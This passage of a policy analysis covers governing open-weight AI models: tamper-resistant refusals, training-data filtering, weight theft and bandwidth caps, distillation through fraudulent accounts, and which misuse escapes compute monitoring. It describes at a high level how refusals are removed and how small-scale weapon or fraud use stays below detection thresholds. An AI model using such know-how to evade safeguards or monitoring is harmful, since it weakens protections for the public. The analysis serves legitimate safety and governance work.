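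Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, but it is difficult to tell how well they have succeeded. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", in which each research team chooses its own attacks and measure of success. A defence can look strong because its designers tested it only against weak attacks. *TamperBench* therefore tests 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against the same nine kinds of tampering. In an earlier paper, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined defences that their designers had reported as durable, and found that small changes to the test could make them fail.

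Data filtering has done better, because it keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model instead of teaching the model to withhold it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material useful for biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information included in a request. They were also small. K3.1 Pro has 400 times as many weights and might work out some of the removed material from general science.

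Moonshot has tried filtering on a frontier-scale model, K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training text and practice tasks but kept general programming skills. The benefit is limited because those skills overlap with hacking. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro on K3, so the filtering presumably affected only what the model learned after K3's pre-training.

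Filtering training data is the safeguard that best suits a condition on access to training compute. A developer has to filter the data before or during the training run, while the provider can still withhold the chips, and inspectors could check the filtering with a method like Shavit's weight snapshots. Filtering would help more against misuse that depends on specialised knowledge, such as making a pathogen, than against fraud or hacking.

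### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the same file the developer could have published, and weights shared with a limited group can also leak. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later. To prevent such leaks, a regulator would have to require good security before training began, because usable versions of the weights exist long before the run ends. The repealed American export control on closed weights would have done little to stop theft.

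Model weights are large enough that a provider has some chance of preventing their theft by limiting outgoing traffic. At 10 gigabits a second, the 4-bit version of K3.1 Pro would take about 19 minutes to copy. But a service that sends its users a million tokens a second needs only about 4 megabytes a second for the text. If the provider capped outgoing traffic at that rate, copying the weights would take about four days even if the thief used the entire connection, and users would soon complain that the service had stopped. The developer would still need a separate, closely guarded way to send weights to other data centres, and the cap would not stop an employee from carrying them out on a few disks.

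After a theft, the cloud provider can close the developer's account, but this only punishes the victim. A state that stole a model would probably run it secretly in its own data centres. A criminal group would need enough memory to hold the weights, so it might rent a few servers under a false name. Petrie and colleagues propose a controlled deployment in which only approved chips can decrypt the weights. This would make the stolen file useless, but it depends on hardware that nobody has built.

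### Copies made through distillation

A rival can also use distillation to approximate a model without ever obtaining its weights. This needs surprisingly little compute if the rival starts from a published model and trains it on the other model's answers. Suppose it has 10 billion tokens of answers and an open-weight model with 37 billion active weights. Training on the answers takes about

6 × 37 billion × 10 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP.

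A cluster of 256 H100s, a third of the remote-access threshold, could train a copy on the original model's answers in about six hours at 40 percent of the cluster's top speed. The copy would not match the original in every respect, because answers show only part of what a model can do, but it might still acquire much of the original's skill in the field the questions covered.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At 1,000 tokens each, the exchanges would total over 16 billion tokens, more than in the example above.

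A condition on the copier's training would rarely catch distillation. The training run is too small, and a provider that asked where the data came from would have to take the customer's word. Conditions on the developer whose model others want to copy would be more useful. Identity checks make it harder to open thousands of accounts, and account monitoring can detect accounts that send systematic questions across a whole field. Both are already on the list of misuse safeguards, so requiring them would also slow distillation. Refusals help a little too, because a copier learns less about weapons from a model that won't discuss them. But the copier can still learn general biology and programming, and has no obligation to train its own model to refuse.

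### What large-scale use still requires

The argument so far concerns someone who wants a modest amount of output, but a company that wants to serve millions of people needs a data centre, even if it got the weights for free. Suppose a service based on K3.1 Pro has 10 million daily users who each use 10,000 tokens a day, including hidden reasoning. That comes to 100 billion tokens a day, which would take about 1,200 H100s on average and more at peak times. A government that used the model to read the messages of 10 million people would need a similar number.

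Fleets of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, need even more. An agent spends much of its time reading code, web pages and the output of its own commands. If it reads and writes 500 tokens a second in total, it needs about half an H100. An estimate based on prices is higher. In Amazon's programming tests, K3.1 Pro took 21.7 minutes and cost $1.58 per task, so an agent working day and night would cost about $105 a day, enough to rent about two H100s at $2 an hour each. Part of the price is presumably the hosting company's profit, so the true need is probably between half an H100 and two. On that basis, 10,000 agents would need between 5,000 and 22,000 H100s.

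Compute providers have some control over use on this scale. A cloud company can leave a model out of the services it manages, or offer it only behind filters that the company runs and tests itself. Few people can run a model of K3.1 Pro's size on their own machines, and most will use whichever hosted version is convenient. Filters at the largest hosts could therefore cover most ordinary use of an open-weight model, including use by people who might be tempted to misuse it but wouldn't go to much trouble to do so.

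The control weakens when customers rent machines and install the model themselves. The provider may be able to tell that they are running inference, but not which model. It could ban a particular model in its contract, but it would mostly learn of violations from complaints. A banned customer could also move to one of the many other companies that rent out chips. If providers agreed to refuse the model, they would face the antitrust problems of any joint boycott, unless the law required them to refuse it.

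### Does inference scaling restore some control?

Having the weights is worth less if the best results require a lot of compute for every answer. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, makes this argument in a report for GovAI. He considers a future in which training compute stays at about the level of GPT-5 while developers use 100 times more compute for each answer. The same chips could then run only a hundredth as many copies of a model. A thief would save little by getting the weights for free, because most of the cost would come from running the model at scale. For the same reason, open-weight models would be less useful to their users and less worrying to governments.

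Ord has grown more cautious about this conclusion. In February 2025, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* said that such rapid scaling would lower the importance of open-weight models. By October he expected it only to "somewhat lower" their importance. He also points out that inference scaling could increase some risks. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs excellent answers to only a few questions, so if more compute per answer improves a model's performance, more models become good enough to help.

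A rough calculation supports Ord's warning. Suppose an ordinary answer from K3.1 Pro takes 10,000 tokens, and a user spends 10,000 times as much compute on one difficult question. Answering it would take about 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP, or 72 minutes on the 24 H100s that hold the model. A company answering 1,000 such questions a day would need about 1,200 H100s, but a terrorist with one question would need only the original 24. The extra compute may not improve the answer much, however, because the gains tend to level off, as Ord acknowledges.

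Because many companies can supply compute for inference, Ord expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls to become less effective at limiting the spread of AI, even if each user needs more compute.

The argument also depends on where developers use the extra compute. They can let a model reason at length during training and then teach a new model to give the same answers without the long reasoning. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, using a slow search to find better moves, training itself to choose those moves immediately, and repeating the process many times. If this worked equally well for language models, the benefit of the extra compute would be in the weights, and a thief would get it without needing that compute.

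### Which misuse a provider could notice

The table estimates how much compute various uses of K3.1 Pro would take. The amounts of work are assumptions, and the chips run at 20 percent of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The upper figures for the agents come from Amazon's price comparison.

| Use | Assumed work | H100s needed | Noticeable from size alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a weapon for one person | 10 million tokens over several weeks | 24, busy for about 7 minutes in total | No |
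| One very hard question | 10,000 times the usual compute | 24 for 72 minutes | No |
| Fraud by email | A million personal messages of 1,000 tokens | 24 for 12 hours | No |
| Small group of hacking agents | 100 agents working day and night | 50 to 220 | Probably not |
| Large fleet of agents | 10,000 agents working day and night | 5,000 to 22,000 | Yes |
| Public chat service | 10 million users a day | 1,200 on average | Yes |

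The remote-access threshold equals about 758 H100s, enough to run 350 to 1,500 agents. A provider that checked every customer above this level would examine only the cases in the last two rows of the table. The threshold Egan and Heim proposed, near the scale of frontier training, might also miss the chat service.

Monitoring compute use is therefore a poor way to detect the misuse that could kill the most people. A biological attack might need only a few good answers, which take far less compute than a careless chat service that a provider would easily notice. Cyberattacks are in between. A criminal group looking for flaws in a few companies' networks could hide among ordinary customers, but an attacker that wanted to search a large part of the world's software at once would need enough compute to stand out. Fraud would be even harder to notice than the table suggests, since a much smaller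 model can write a convincing email and may run on a single graphics card.

Identity checks could still help below these thresholds. A provider that knows who rents 24 H100s can give the police a name after an attack, even if nothing looked suspicious beforehand. But to prevent the attack, it would need a reason to suspect that customer among thousands of similar ones.

### A ban on publishing as a condition of training

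Providers lose most of their influence once a model's weights are public. Before supplying compute for training, a supplier could therefore make developers promise not to publish the weights. This condition applies while the developer still needs the supplier, unlike an order to a host or a customer check. It also avoids an irreversible mistake, because a developer can later publish a harmless model that a regulator kept closed for too long, but nobody can take back a dangerous model once it is public.

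A provider could punish a broken promise by cutting off the developer's access to compute. This would badly hurt a company that needed to serve customers and train its next model, but it would matter much less to a group that only wanted to publish one model. A large deposit, which the developer would lose if the weights became public, would deter more developers. The developer should probably lose the deposit even if the weights leaked, because otherwise it could publish a model and blame a thief, but this rule would also punish developers whose weights really were stolen.

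K3 probably did not reach 10^26 FLOP, so a ban would also need a lower threshold. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP might cover K3.

The ban would do little if only American developers had to obey it. The best open-weight model, K3.1 Pro, is Chinese, so stopping Amazon from publishing Ergo would not have put the best published model any further behind the frontier. If only Chinese developers stopped publishing, users would have Ergo instead, a difference of 84 days on Raschka's measure. A longer delay would require a ban covering both countries and probably France, where Mistral also publishes its models. American suppliers could try to impose the condition on Chinese developers that rent chips abroad, but developers with enough chips of their own could ignore it.

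The companies that would enforce the condition also have mixed interests. Amazon is one of the largest compute providers. It published Ergo on December 1, 2026, because customers had asked for models they could run on their own hardware and adapt with their own data. Amazon might enforce a rule that bound all developers equally, but it would have little reason to adopt one voluntarily.

Publishing weights has benefits that a total ban would sacrifice. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants without an internet connection. A ban that started at 10^25 FLOP would spare models of that size, which are far below any frontier threshold, but it would affect security teams. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations find flaws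 in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The ban would also leave countries without their own chips more dependent on foreign companies.

The US government considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A law would probably face a First Amendment challenge. A private supplier could impose the same condition by contract without that problem, but its customers could go elsewhere.

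A narrower condition seems easier to defend. The developer would agree not to publish the weights until a regulator had tested what the model could do with its refusals removed. If the model could not give serious help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, the developer would be free to publish. Otherwise it could offer the model only as a service, with filters and monitoring, until defences had improved. This would also reward developers for filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data, because their models would be more likely to pass the test.

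The tests need not take long. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on October 24, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by November 4. It had also left time before publishing K3's weights, which its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* promised by July 27. The British and American institutes released their preliminary results on July 23. A mandatory wait of a month or two would allow more thorough tests, including those that need specialists to assess whether a model can help with biological weapons.

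Moonshot already has a voluntary rule of this kind and says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is permissive because it allows Moonshot to publish any ability that a closed model already has, even if filters and account monitoring restrict that model's use. Publishing can therefore create a new danger without extending the frontier. A regulator would do better to ask what the model adds to the tools that criminals can already use without supervision.

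The Chinese government may be open to such a rule for cyberattacks. Its draft export controls would ban the export of AI technology that generates malware and restrict tools that find software flaws, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*. But the draft is lenient towards open-source exports, and unless the final version changes that, a Chinese developer might still be able to publish a model it could not sell abroad.
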